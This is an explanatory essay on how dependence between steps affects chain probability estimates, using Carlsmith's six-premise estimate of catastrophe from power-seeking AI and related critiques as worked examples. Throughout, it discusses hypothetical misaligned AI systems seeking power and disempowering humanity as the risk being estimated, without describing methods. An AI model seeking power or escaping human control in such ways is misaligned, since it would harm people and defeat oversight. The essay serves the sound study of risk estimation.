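# Representing dependence between the steps of a probability chain

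## Chain estimates, dependence and the example used throughout

A chain estimate is a probability for an outcome, reached by splitting the outcome into steps that must all happen for it to occur, judging how likely each step is, and multiplying. The product is the probability that all the steps happen. Forecasters use the method when there is no record of past cases to count, as with an accident in a new kind of reactor or a catastrophe from a technology that nobody has built yet. A chain is also easier to dispute than a single guess at the outcome, which doesn't show the reasoning behind it, because a critic can point to the step that looks wrong and put in a different number.

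Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give a wrong answer even when each probability is right on its own. Steps often share causes, so if one happens, the probability of the others changes, and the product of separately judged probabilities can be several times too low or too high. Representing dependence means including this link in the calculation, either by rewording the questions or by building a full model of how the steps depend on each other. Nuclear safety engineers and structured finance analysts worked on this problem well before AI forecasters did, but AI risk provides an unusually explicit chain to start from.

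### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that by 2070 humanity loses control of AI systems that seek power, and that the result is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote it while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He restricts the argument to systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and their models of the world represent the effects of gaining power fairly accurately. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

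| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the steps above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.208 |
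| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, with high impact (over $1 trillion of damage, say) | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| 5. This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't satisfy one of the premises. For example, systems could be dangerous without meeting his definition of APS. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, and in an author's note of May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* also gives a figure above 10%, but this is the chance that he lives to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity, a slightly different event with no fixed date.

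Small changes to several steps can double the total, even if none of them would look like a change of mind on its own. If the first five probabilities each rise by 15% of their value (so 0.65 becomes about 0.75 and 0.40 becomes 0.46) and the sixth stays the same, the product rises from 5% to just over 10%.

### Marginal and conditional probability

The middle column of the table has a condition in its heading, and a good deal hangs on it. The marginal probability of a step, written P(B), is its probability judged on its own, without assuming the other steps. The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. Formally it is the share of A's probability in which B happens too:

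P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Two events are independent when P(B|A) = P(B), that is, when learning of one leaves the probability of the other where it was. Multiplying the definition through by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) P(B|A), and doing the same with a third event gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) P(B|A) P(C|A,B)

The last factor is the probability of C given that both A and B have happened, and the rule extends to any number of steps. It holds for any events in any order, whether or not they are independent, as long as each factor is conditional on everything before it. The shortcut P(A) P(B) P(C), which uses only marginal probabilities, is correct only if the steps are independent or the effects of dependence happen to cancel.

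"Given that A has happened" covers both what A causes and what A is evidence for. In Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps, these have opposite effects. A trillion dollars of damage from AI systems would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, which lowers the probability of step 5. As a precedent, he notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. But the damage would also be evidence that milder warnings had not led to a fix and that the technical problem was still unsolved, which raises the probability. His 0.40 for step 5 is a net judgement of both effects, in a world where he thinks things already look dire.

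Carlsmith states the conditions in the wording of his premises. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he begins discussing incentives by asking the audience to suppose that the systems can be built, and begins discussing alignment by asking them to suppose that the incentives exist as well. Restatements of the argument can easily lose these conditions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents the same six premises as unconditional claims and notes the change in a footnote. The change does no harm there, because his purpose is to question the reasoning behind the third and fourth premises.

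A reader who put a probability on the unconditional version of each step and multiplied them would get an answer that is far too low. AI systems can't disempower humanity by seeking power unless somebody is able to build them and they do seek power, so step 5 more or less contains steps 1 and 4. On Carlsmith's numbers, and leaving aside routes that skip a premise, the marginal probability is about 0.135 for step 4 and about 0.054 for step 5. Multiplying the marginals of steps 1, 4 and 5 gives 0.65 × 0.135 × 0.054, or roughly 0.005. The probability that all three happen is about 0.054, more than ten times as much. The product is too low because the marginals of the later steps already include the early steps, so multiplying counts the early steps more than once.

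Carlsmith's appendix gives enough numbers to estimate the dependence between two of his premises. He restates the argument without the premise about incentives and puts the alignment premise at 0.35 instead of 0.40 because, he explains, a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy without strong incentives. The 0.35 has to be an average over worlds with strong incentives (80% of them, at 0.40) and worlds without, so 0.35 = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × x, and x = 0.15. This is a rough estimate because it comes from round numbers, but it implies that strong incentives more than double the probability of the alignment premise. It is disputed whether people who are asked for conditional probabilities manage to give them, and Carlsmith lists the difficulty of imagining that the earlier premises have come true among the possible biases in his method.

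### Dependence between events and dependence between estimates

Suppose a traveller needs to take a bus and then a ferry. High winds that keep the ferry in port also bring trees down on the coast road and stop the bus, so the ferry is more likely to run on a day when the bus runs. This is dependence between events, and it exists whether or not anyone estimates their probabilities.

Now suppose there is no wind, so the bus and the ferry fail for unrelated reasons, but the traveller got both probabilities from the same optimistic friend. If the friend's estimate for the bus is too high, the estimate for the ferry probably is too. This is dependence between estimates, where the errors are correlated even though the failures are independent.

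The second kind also moves the total. Say the traveller thinks it equally likely that both services run 90% of the time and that both run 50% of the time. The best single figure for each is 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But the chance of getting across is either 0.81 or 0.25, and the average of those is 0.53. In general, if p and q are the uncertain probabilities of two events that are independent once p and q are known, the expected total is

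E[pq] = E[p] E[q] + Cov(p, q)

where E is the average over the estimator's uncertainty and Cov, the covariance, is positive when p and q tend to be high together. Here it is 0.04.

The two kinds of dependence can look alike to the traveller, because either way, seeing the bus arrive is a reason to be more confident that the ferry will run. They need different remedies, however. A year of timetable records would settle how often each service runs and so correct the friend's errors, but the wind would still stop both services.

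A footnote in Carlsmith's report gives a good example of dependence between estimates. When he enters high-end values for all the premises together, the total comes to about 40%. He says that drawing each premise's value from a range narrows the spread but misses certain sorts of correlation. His central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are on his mind. A mood affects more than one premise. Drawing each value separately assumes that pessimism about the third premise is unrelated to pessimism about the fifth, so it produces too few totals in which all the values are high or all are low.

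### Four steps and one hidden condition

The arithmetic of dependence is easier to follow in a smaller chain with made-up numbers. In this chain, an outcome requires four steps, which all depend on the same underlying problem. That problem could be, for example, getting AI systems to pursue the objectives their developers intend. It is equally likely to be hard or easy, and nobody knows which. Each step has probability 0.8 if the problem is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. Within either state the steps are independent, so once the state is known, learning that one step happened doesn't change the probability of the next.

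The marginal probability of each step is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Someone who judges the steps one at a time and gets every one of them exactly right will write down 0.5 four times, multiply, and report 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The true total comes from multiplying within each state and then averaging:

0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 0.2048 + 0.0008 = 0.2056

That is 3.3 times the product of the marginals. Nearly all of it comes from the hard state, because four steps in a row happen fairly often there and almost never in the easy state.

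The chain rule gives the same figure by a different calculation. The chance that the problem is hard starts at 0.5. The first step is four times as likely if the problem is hard as if it is easy, so once that step has happened, this chance rises to 0.8. The second step therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it also happens, the chance that the problem is hard rises again, and so on for each later step.

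| Step | Chance that the problem is hard, given the earlier steps | Conditional probability of the step | Total so far | Product of marginals so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.340 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.260 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.791 | 0.2056 | 0.0625 |

No step in this example causes another. The conditional probabilities rise only because the earlier steps are evidence about the later ones. They level off just under 0.8, so a fifth or sixth step would each reduce the joint probability by only about a fifth, while the product of marginals would halve each time. The ratio between the two grows with every step, from 1.4 after two steps to 2.1 after three and 3.3 after four.

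Real chains rarely have such a clean switch, but one commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* proposes a candidate, the arrival date of APS systems. The commenter argues that if they come by 2035, progress after that is likely to be fast and alignment research will have had little time, so the probability of catastrophe would be around 50%. The commenter expects Carlsmith to grant at least a 10% chance that they arrive that early. That branch alone would then contribute 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%, which equals the 2021 total before any later arrivals are counted. Carlsmith's lower total suggests that he would reject the 50%, but the date would still affect the third, fourth and fifth steps together, as hardness does in the four-step example.

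### When any one event is enough

Positive dependence, where each event makes the others more likely, raised the earlier total because all four steps had to happen. It lowers the total when any one of the same four events is enough to bring about the outcome. If the events are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375. With the hidden condition, the probability that none happens is 0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 0.2056, so the probability of at least one is 0.794.

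Positive dependence makes events more likely to all happen or all fail to happen than if they were independent. This raises the probability of "all four" and lowers the probability of "at least one". Negative dependence has the opposite effect. For example, a frightening accident might make a second event less likely by prompting new rules. If each event has an overall probability of 0.5, but the second has a probability of only 0.3 when the first happens, then both happen with probability 0.15, instead of 0.25 under independence, and at least one happens with probability 0.85 instead of 0.75.

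An estimator therefore has to know how the events combine before saying which way an assumption of independence will err. Carlsmith's appendix restates his chain as six ways of avoiding catastrophe, any one of which is sufficient, and puts the probability of avoiding it at about 95%. The two versions agree because he tried to keep his numbers consistent across them. A reader who judged the six ways separately and treated them as independent would overestimate the chance that at least one works. In the four-step example, the same mistake gives a 94% chance of escape when the right figure is 79%.

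Some critics think any one of several failures would be enough to cause catastrophe. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli argues that Carlsmith should frame the question as reaching a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely, rather than as avoiding catastrophe. Eli thinks Carlsmith's framing may bias estimates of the risk downwards, and likens this worry to Nate Soares's point that it might be more natural to split the risk disjunctively, into alternatives, than conjunctively, into things that must all occur. That may be right, but an estimate based on separate ways to fail must account for shared causes, just as a chain estimate must. If alignment turns out to be easy, many of the failures become unlikely together, so multiplying their separate chances of not happening would overstate the risk.

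## Check whether the step probabilities already include the dependence

Whether a chain estimate needs correcting for dependence depends on whether its step probabilities are conditional or marginal. If each one is conditional on the earlier steps, and the estimator considered everything those steps would reveal, the product is exact. In the four-step example, multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the true total of 0.2056, so there is no need to add a correlation. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives 0.0625, which leaves out the dependence.

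A reader can't tell from the numbers alone whether they are marginal or conditional probabilities. Any list of values between 0 and 1 is a correct set of conditional probabilities for some set of events, so writing 0.5 four times is a mistake only if the estimator believes that the steps share a cause. A heading such as "given the steps above" doesn't settle the matter, because people can write it and still judge each step largely in isolation. Many real estimates probably fall between the two. Suppose an estimator moves each probability in the example only half as far from 0.5 as the earlier steps justify, and writes 0.5, 0.59, 0.63 and 0.65. The product is about 0.12, which is about twice the product of the marginals but not much more than half the true joint probability.

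### Assuming a step and learning from it

People may interpret the question "Suppose that step 1 has happened. How likely is step 2?" in two ways. Some will assume step 1 without changing their other beliefs. In the example, they still consider the underlying problem equally likely to be hard or easy, so they answer 0.50. Others will ask what they would believe if they learned that step 1 had happened. They would then suspect that the problem is hard, so they answer 0.68, which is the value the chain rule requires.

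Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, connect this difference to grammatical mood. When we suppose something in the indicative, we consider what we would expect on learning that it is true, and when we suppose it in the subjunctive, we consider how things would be if it were true. Their example is adapted from the philosopher Ernest Adams. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did, since Kennedy was certainly shot. But if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

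Each mood has its own rule for changing probabilities. The rule for indicative suppositions is conditionalization, which removes every possibility in which the supposition is false and scales up the others in proportion. This is the ordinary definition of P(B|A). For subjunctive suppositions, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule called imaging in 1976. It takes the probability of each possibility in which the supposition is false and moves it to the most similar possibility in which the supposition is true. The two rules reproduce the two answers in the example:

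| | Before | Learning that step 1 happened (conditionalization) | Assuming step 1 (imaging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem hard, step 1 happens | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Problem hard, step 1 doesn't happen | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem easy, step 1 happens | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Problem easy, step 1 doesn't happen | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of step 2** | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the most similar possibility is one where the problem is exactly as hard and step 2 turns out the same way. The large share of probability on "easy, and step 1 doesn't happen" therefore stays on possibilities where the problem is easy. Conditionalization removes that share because step 1 doesn't happen in those cases.

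Assuming a step in this way keeps its effects but leaves out its value as evidence, so the probability of a later step can still differ from its marginal probability. Someone who pictures the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step as a freak event will include the recalls and new laws that follow but leave out the bad news about the technical problem, and so will put the probability of permanent disempowerment too low.

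The word "suppose" is harmless if the reader takes it in the indicative. Eva and colleagues quote Thomas Bayes, who in 1763 stated the rule for two events using the probability of the second "on the supposition the first happens".

### Experiments on supposing and learning

In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested whether people make the same judgement when they suppose something as when they learn it. In one experiment, 60 Princeton undergraduates estimated how likely Bill Clinton was to have won, or lost, particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election. A control group of 20 received no other information. Another 20 were asked to suppose that he had won (or lost) a second state, and the remaining 20 watched the experimenter look up the second state's result on a website. These two groups estimated the chance of another win if the second state was a win, and of another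 loss if it was a loss.

The average estimate was 0.51 in the control group, 0.53 among the students who supposed the other result and 0.64 among those who learned it, so supposing had almost no effect. Since 60% of the pairs of states went the same way, the supposers' average was too low and the learners' slightly too high. On a standard penalty score, where lower means more accurate, the learners scored 0.18 and the supposers 0.25, which is what a student would score by answering 0.5 every time.

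Two earlier experiments by the same group used decks of 20 cards, each with an animal and a coloured square. Students saw the deck, drew a card, and estimated the chance of a colour given an animal or the reverse. Here learners and supposers gave nearly the same average estimates, but the averages would have been close to 0.5 anyway, because the researchers chose at random which of the two colours or animals to ask about. In both experiments, supposers' answers were further from the true proportions than learners' answers. In the first they were also more extreme, which doesn't fit the idea that supposing simply has a weaker effect.

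Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who suppose a condition fail to imagine what it would be like to believe it. The election result supports that explanation, but it comes from small groups of students who had to imagine only one condition at a time. It can't show how large the shortfall would be for a researcher who has spent months on a six-step argument. Such a researcher has had more practice but has to imagine up to five conditions together.

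### The dispute over multiple stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the way long chains produce low totals. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes his account of the causes: people don't update far enough on the earlier stages, they forget that an outcome can happen without every stage on the list, and they give each stage a middling probability, so a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely.

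Only the first of these is about dependence, but the habit of giving middling probabilities makes it worse. Suppose a sealed box holds ten marbles, all of one colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The probability of drawing ten red marbles is one third, because if the first is red, the rest must be too. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives about 1 in 59,000. An estimator who understands the set-up but is reluctant to go above 0.8 would get about 0.04, which is still far too low. When steps share a strong common cause, the correct conditional probabilities can be close to 1, and the estimator has to be willing to use them.

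A reply jokingly called the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" is that the chain rule is true, so a wrong total must come from wrong numbers or from steps that the outcome doesn't need. This is correct and consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, which is about what people do when they estimate the numbers. People can also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which they judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. Breaking the story into steps is a good way to correct that.

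Carlsmith accepts that assigning probabilities to many premises can bias the total, but he doesn't think the remedy is to stop decomposing, because a direct forecast of the conclusion, or an argument with very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen. He tried a version of his own argument with three premises: it becomes possible to build APS systems (0.65), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy (0.35), and deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe (0.20). The product is 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from six premises.

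These two versions can be checked against each other. The six-premise total is 0.0514, and dividing it by 0.65 × 0.35 gives 0.23. The last figure in the short version should be at least that high, because the short version also covers catastrophes in which there were no strong incentives to build the systems. His 0.20 is slightly too low to be consistent with the rest, though rounding could explain the gap. The agreement between the versions is weak evidence that he updated enough, because he was trying to match the first set of estimates when he made the second, and he says he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

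Shortening the argument doesn't bring critics' estimates much closer to Carlsmith's. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* praises the report but calls its 5% estimate much too low. The reviewer assigns 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95 to the premises of a three-premise version, which gives about 77%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is and how well civilisation would respond, and that part would remain even if both sides conditioned each premise perfectly on the earlier ones.

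### A staged estimate that claims to be conditional

A more recent exchange shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has conditioned properly. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He listed five things that could prevent this and gave each a probability assuming the ones before it had failed.

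| What could prevent the catastrophe | Probability that it does, if those above fail | Probability that all have failed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Better alignment methods work | 0.70 | 0.081 |
| A near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 0.60 | 0.032 |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 0.20 | 0.026 |

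Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple stage fallacy and denied committing it, saying he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages. He contrasted his chain with one by the forecaster Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's candidacy into stages. He argued that Trump would very likely get through the later stages if he got through the first three, but that in the AI case the remaining stages stay uncertain even after the first few have gone badly.

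Harms replies that someone can claim to have conditioned without having done so. His best evidence is the list of reasons for optimism at the third stage, which includes developers' ability to direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning (rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour). But the third stage assumes that ordinary training, including this reinforcement learning, has already failed to produce alignment. Harms finds the same problem in several other items, such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He thinks the same evidence has raised the probability of rescue at two stages.

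He suggests merging the second and third stages and putting the chance of success at 91%. This leaves the total unchanged, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. But an estimator may hesitate to write 91% for "alignment works out one way or another", even if they would readily write 70% for each of the two stages. Harms would go further and use only two stages: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether things turn out fine if they do.

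The overlap can change the total a good deal. As an illustration, if the failure of ordinary training lowered the chance of success for better methods from 70% to 40%, the total would rise from 2.6% to 5.2%. If the chance of a shutdown also fell from 60% to 30%, because a world that had failed twice was probably also bad at reacting to warnings, the total would be 9.1%. Harms shows that some of the reasons are no longer available at the third stage, but not how far the probability should fall without them. Somebody could still defend 70% by arguing that researchers will invent methods nobody has thought of yet, which is the sort of argument Harms says he was expecting.

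Part of his reply has the same weakness. He lists five things that have to go right for a near miss to save humanity, from the AI being frightening enough to a more or less permanent ban. He then uses Bentham's Bulldog's own arithmetic to show that five probabilities of 80% multiply to about a third. But if people had noticed a frightening incident and joined together to stop the systems, that would be some evidence that they could also win and enforce a ban, so the later probabilities should probably be higher than the earlier ones.

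Harms also gives an example in which careless conditioning makes the risk look too high. Someone might assume that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year, and multiply that over a hundred years to get a 63% chance that everyone dies. But using 99% for every year ignores that by 2093, people would have lived alongside superintelligence for decades, and their survival would be strong evidence that it was safe.

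### Surprise as evidence for a rival model

An earlier step can be evidence about the world, such as how hard a problem is, and also about whose model of the world is right. If a step happens that the estimator thought unlikely and someone else thought likely, the estimator should trust that person more when judging the next step. This applies particularly to AI risk, because people often build these chains in response to someone whose estimate is higher than theirs.

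Suppose an estimator's model gives each of four steps a probability of 0.5, a rival model gives each 0.9, and the steps are independent within each model. The estimator thinks the first model is 80% likely to be right and the rival 20%. The first step then has probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. If it happens, the chance that the rival is right rises to 31%, then to 45% after the second step and 59% after the third. The conditional probabilities of the four steps are therefore 0.58, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.74, which multiply to 0.18. The estimator's model alone gives 0.06, and using 0.58 for every step gives 0.11.

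This kind of update is hard to make. The estimator may learn that the rival's predictions were good without learning why, and then has to judge the next step by deferring to a way of thinking that still seems wrong. Someone who has worked through every premise in detail can therefore still leave out most of this dependence.

The argument supports raising the probability of a later step, though, only if the models that gave high probabilities to the early steps also give a high probability to that one. Somebody may expect powerful AI soon because research is going smoothly, and expect alignment research to go smoothly for the same reason. If powerful AI does arrive early, that person deserves more trust, and the probability that alignment is hard should fall. Carlsmith's reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability mostly gave the others higher probabilities too, but there are few reviewers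 to compare.

There is a formal result with a similar flavour in the theory of logical induction. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Its defining property is that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited gains against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Let ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on be statements that a single efficient algorithm produces one after another, all of them together consistent with the axioms that the reasoner works from. Then

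Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ | ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

where Pₙ is the reasoner's probability at stage n. After conditioning on enough correct statements from the same simple source, the reasoner becomes almost certain of the next one, however doubtful that statement looked on its own.

The theorem shows that an ideal reasoner would eventually come to trust a source by conditioning on its successes alone. It doesn't specify how many successes this takes, so it places no limit on the conditional probability of a fourth or sixth step. Two simple sources could agree on the first six statements and contradict each other on the seventh, where the reasoner can't be nearly certain of both. The steps in an AI risk argument are also a short list of events chosen by hand, not an endless sequence produced by one algorithm. The theorem supports the direction of the argument about rival models, but it doesn't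 show that any particular person has updated too little.

### Counting the dependence twice

If the step probabilities are already conditional, raising the total because the steps look related counts the dependence twice. In the example, dependence raises the total for the first two steps from 0.25 to 0.34, a factor of 1.36. An estimator who starts from the correct conditional probabilities and then multiplies by 1.36 because the steps share a cause will get 0.5 × 0.68 × 1.36 = 0.46 instead of 0.34.

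The 0.46 doesn't look obviously wrong, but the error is easier to see with all four steps. The factor for four steps is 3.29, and applying it to the correct total gives 0.68. That is impossible, because each step happens only half the time and all four can't happen more often than any one of them does.

Dependence between estimates can lead to the same mistake. For the traveller with the optimistic friend, the covariance raised the chance of getting across from 0.49 to 0.53. But the traveller could instead have estimated the ferry's chance of running after seeing the bus arrive. That chance is 0.757, because the bus's arrival is evidence that both services run 90% of the time rather than 50%. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.757 already gives 0.53, so adding the covariance would count the dependence twice.

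Anyone who draws the step probabilities from ranges in a simulation has to know what the ranges describe. If they show the estimator's uncertainty before any step has happened, and their central figures haven't been adjusted for what the earlier steps would reveal about the later ones, the draws need to be correlated. If the central figures have been adjusted, multiplying them already gives the right total.

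A factor can't correct estimates that are only partly conditional. If an estimator made half the necessary update and wrote 0.59 for the second step, the two-step total is 0.295. That is too low, but multiplying it by 1.36 gives 0.40, which is too high. The only way to get 0.34 is to judge the second step again.

### Tests that a reader can run

One check is to **reverse the order of the steps**. The chain rule works in any order, so P(A) P(B|A) has to equal P(B) P(A|B). On Carlsmith's numbers, once it is possible to build APS systems, the probability of both strong incentives and a hard alignment problem is 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32. His shorter version puts the alignment premise at 0.35 without assuming strong incentives, so the probability of strong incentives given the alignment premise has to be 0.32 / 0.35, or about 0.91. A reader who uses his numbers should therefore raise the probability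 of strong incentives from 80% to 91% after learning that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy. If that seems wrong, at least one of the three numbers has to change. The test won't catch someone who ignores the dependence in both directions, because P(A) P(B) is the same in either order.

One check is to ask for the joint probability directly, ideally before any multiplication, so that the product doesn't influence the answer. If someone puts the first step at 0.5 and the chance that both steps happen at 0.35, the implied conditional probability of the second step is 0.70. If the same person entered 0.5 for the second step in the chain, the two answers reflect different beliefs about how the steps are connected. The direct answer isn't necessarily better, because the conjunction fallacy can push it up, but the gap shows that the second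 step's probability needs re-examining.

**The estimator should be able to say what each step, if it happened, would reveal about the later ones.** Carlsmith does this for his fourth premise. He writes that the probability of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" given the second and third premises, since people are then probably building systems that are misaligned but tempting to deploy. He also considers that the fourth premise requires people to have responded inadequately to earlier warnings. It then helps to go through the reasons behind each number and cross out any that an earlier step has already ruled out, as Harms did with reinforcement learning.

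An estimator can also ask how likely a step is if an earlier one doesn't happen. In the example, if step 1 doesn't happen, the problem is probably easy and step 2 has a probability of only 0.32. The two conditional probabilities have to average out to the marginal one, and they do, since 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.50. An estimator who answers 0.5 in both cases is claiming that the two steps are independent. That may be true of some pairs of steps, but an estimator who has just described a shared cause can't consistently claim it.

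These tests need someone who can answer questions. If a published list of probabilities is unclearly worded and its author isn't available, it is safer to treat the numbers as marginal and calculate the full range of totals they allow.

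## Bound the total when the dependence is unknown

The marginal probabilities of the steps aren't enough to calculate the total, but they are enough to calculate its lowest and highest possible values, which are called the Fréchet bounds.

The steps can't all happen more often than any one of them does, so the total is at most the smallest step probability. The lower limit comes from counting failures. The outcome fails to occur if at least one step fails, and this is most likely when the failures never overlap, so that each one blocks the outcome on an occasion when the other steps would have allowed it. The probability of at least one failure is then the sum of the separate failure probabilities, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ). Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the lower limit, or zero if the answer is negative:

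max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ total ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

Suppose four steps each have a probability of 0.9. If their failures never overlap, one of them fails 40% of the time and the total is 0.60. If all four always fail together, they fail 10% of the time and the total is 0.90. Independence gives 0.656, much closer to the bottom of the range than the top.

The matching bounds for "at least one step happens" are

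max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

Here the upper limit applies when the events never overlap, and the lower limit applies when the less likely events happen only alongside the most likely one.

| Four steps, each with probability | All happen: lowest | Independent | Highest | At least one happens: lowest | Independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.656 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 1 |
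| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.9375 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.344 | 0.40 |

The lower limit on the probability that all the steps happen reaches zero once their failure probabilities add up to 1, so it is rarely useful for a long chain. For ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each, the probability that all of them happen could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

The Fréchet upper limit can be the right answer in a real argument. Carlsmith's fifth step more or less contains his first and fourth, so the probability of all three is the marginal probability of the fifth, about 0.054, which is the upper limit. A reader who mistook all six numbers in his table for marginal probabilities could conclude only that the total lies between 0 and 0.40. This doesn't undermine his 5%, because he meant the numbers to be conditional.

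### Adding what the estimator does know

The Fréchet bounds allow strange kinds of dependence. In the running example, where four steps at 0.5 share a hidden cause, a total of zero would mean the four steps can never all happen, and a total of 0.50 would mean any one of them guarantees the other three. An estimator who doesn't believe these extremes knows something about the dependence and can use that knowledge to narrow the range.

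The simplest assumption to add is that a step's probability, given that other steps have happened, is never below its marginal probability. Each factor in the chain rule is then at least the step's marginal probability, so the total can't be lower than the product of the marginals. In the running example, this raises the lower limit from 0 to 0.0625.

The estimator has to check this assumption for each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, because checking only pairs of steps can miss dependence among three or more. For example, three events on two fair coin tosses could be heads on the first, heads on the second, and exactly one head. Each event has probability 0.5 and each pair is independent, with joint probability 0.25, but all three can never happen together. The assumption can also be false for a particular step, as it would be for Carlsmith's fifth if the damage in his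 fourth mainly led to new laws.

Joint probabilities can lower the upper limit on the total. If the estimator puts the probability that the first two steps both happen at 0.34, the total can't exceed 0.34, since all four steps can't happen more often than those two do. In the running example, this one judgement lowers the upper limit by almost a third. The best pair to ask about is the one least likely to happen together.

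### Solving for the bounds

When an estimator knows several joint probabilities, a linear programme gives the exact bounds. This is a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum when the unknown quantities have to satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. For the running example, let q₀ be the probability that none of the four steps happens, q₁ the probability that exactly one does, and so on up to q₄, which is the total. None of these can be negative, and they have to satisfy

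q₀ + q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ = 1

q₁ + 2q₂ + 3q₃ + 4q₄ = 2

q₂ + 3q₃ + 6q₄ = 2.04

The second equation is for the average number of steps that happen. Each of the four happens half the time, so the average is two. The third is for the average number of pairs of steps that happen together. There are six pairs, each with probability 0.34, so the average is 2.04. When three steps happen they make three pairs, and when four happen they make six.

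Since q₂ and q₃ can't be negative, 6q₄ is at most 2.04 and the total is at most 0.34. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives 2q₄ − q₁ − q₂ = 0.04. The total is therefore 0.02 + (q₁ + q₂)/2, which can't be less than 0.02.

Suppose the estimator also knows that every group of three happens together with probability 0.26. There are four such groups, which adds one more equation:

q₃ + 4q₄ = 1.04

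The total is now at most 0.26. Using this equation to replace q₃ in the pairs equation gives q₂ = 6q₄ − 1.08, so the total is at least 0.18.

| What the estimator knows besides the four marginal probabilities | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| No step becomes less likely because others have happened | 0.0625 | 0.50 |
| Every pair has probability 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
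| Both of these | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Every pair has probability 0.34 and every triple 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The true total, 0.2056, lies within every range. Even with all six pairs known, the lower limit is only 0.02 because of one odd possibility, in which no steps happen 34% of the time, exactly three happen 64% of the time, and all four happen 2% of the time. After any three steps had happened, the fourth would have a probability of only 0.11. Few estimators would believe that about steps with a common cause, and ruling it out raises the lower limit to 0.10.

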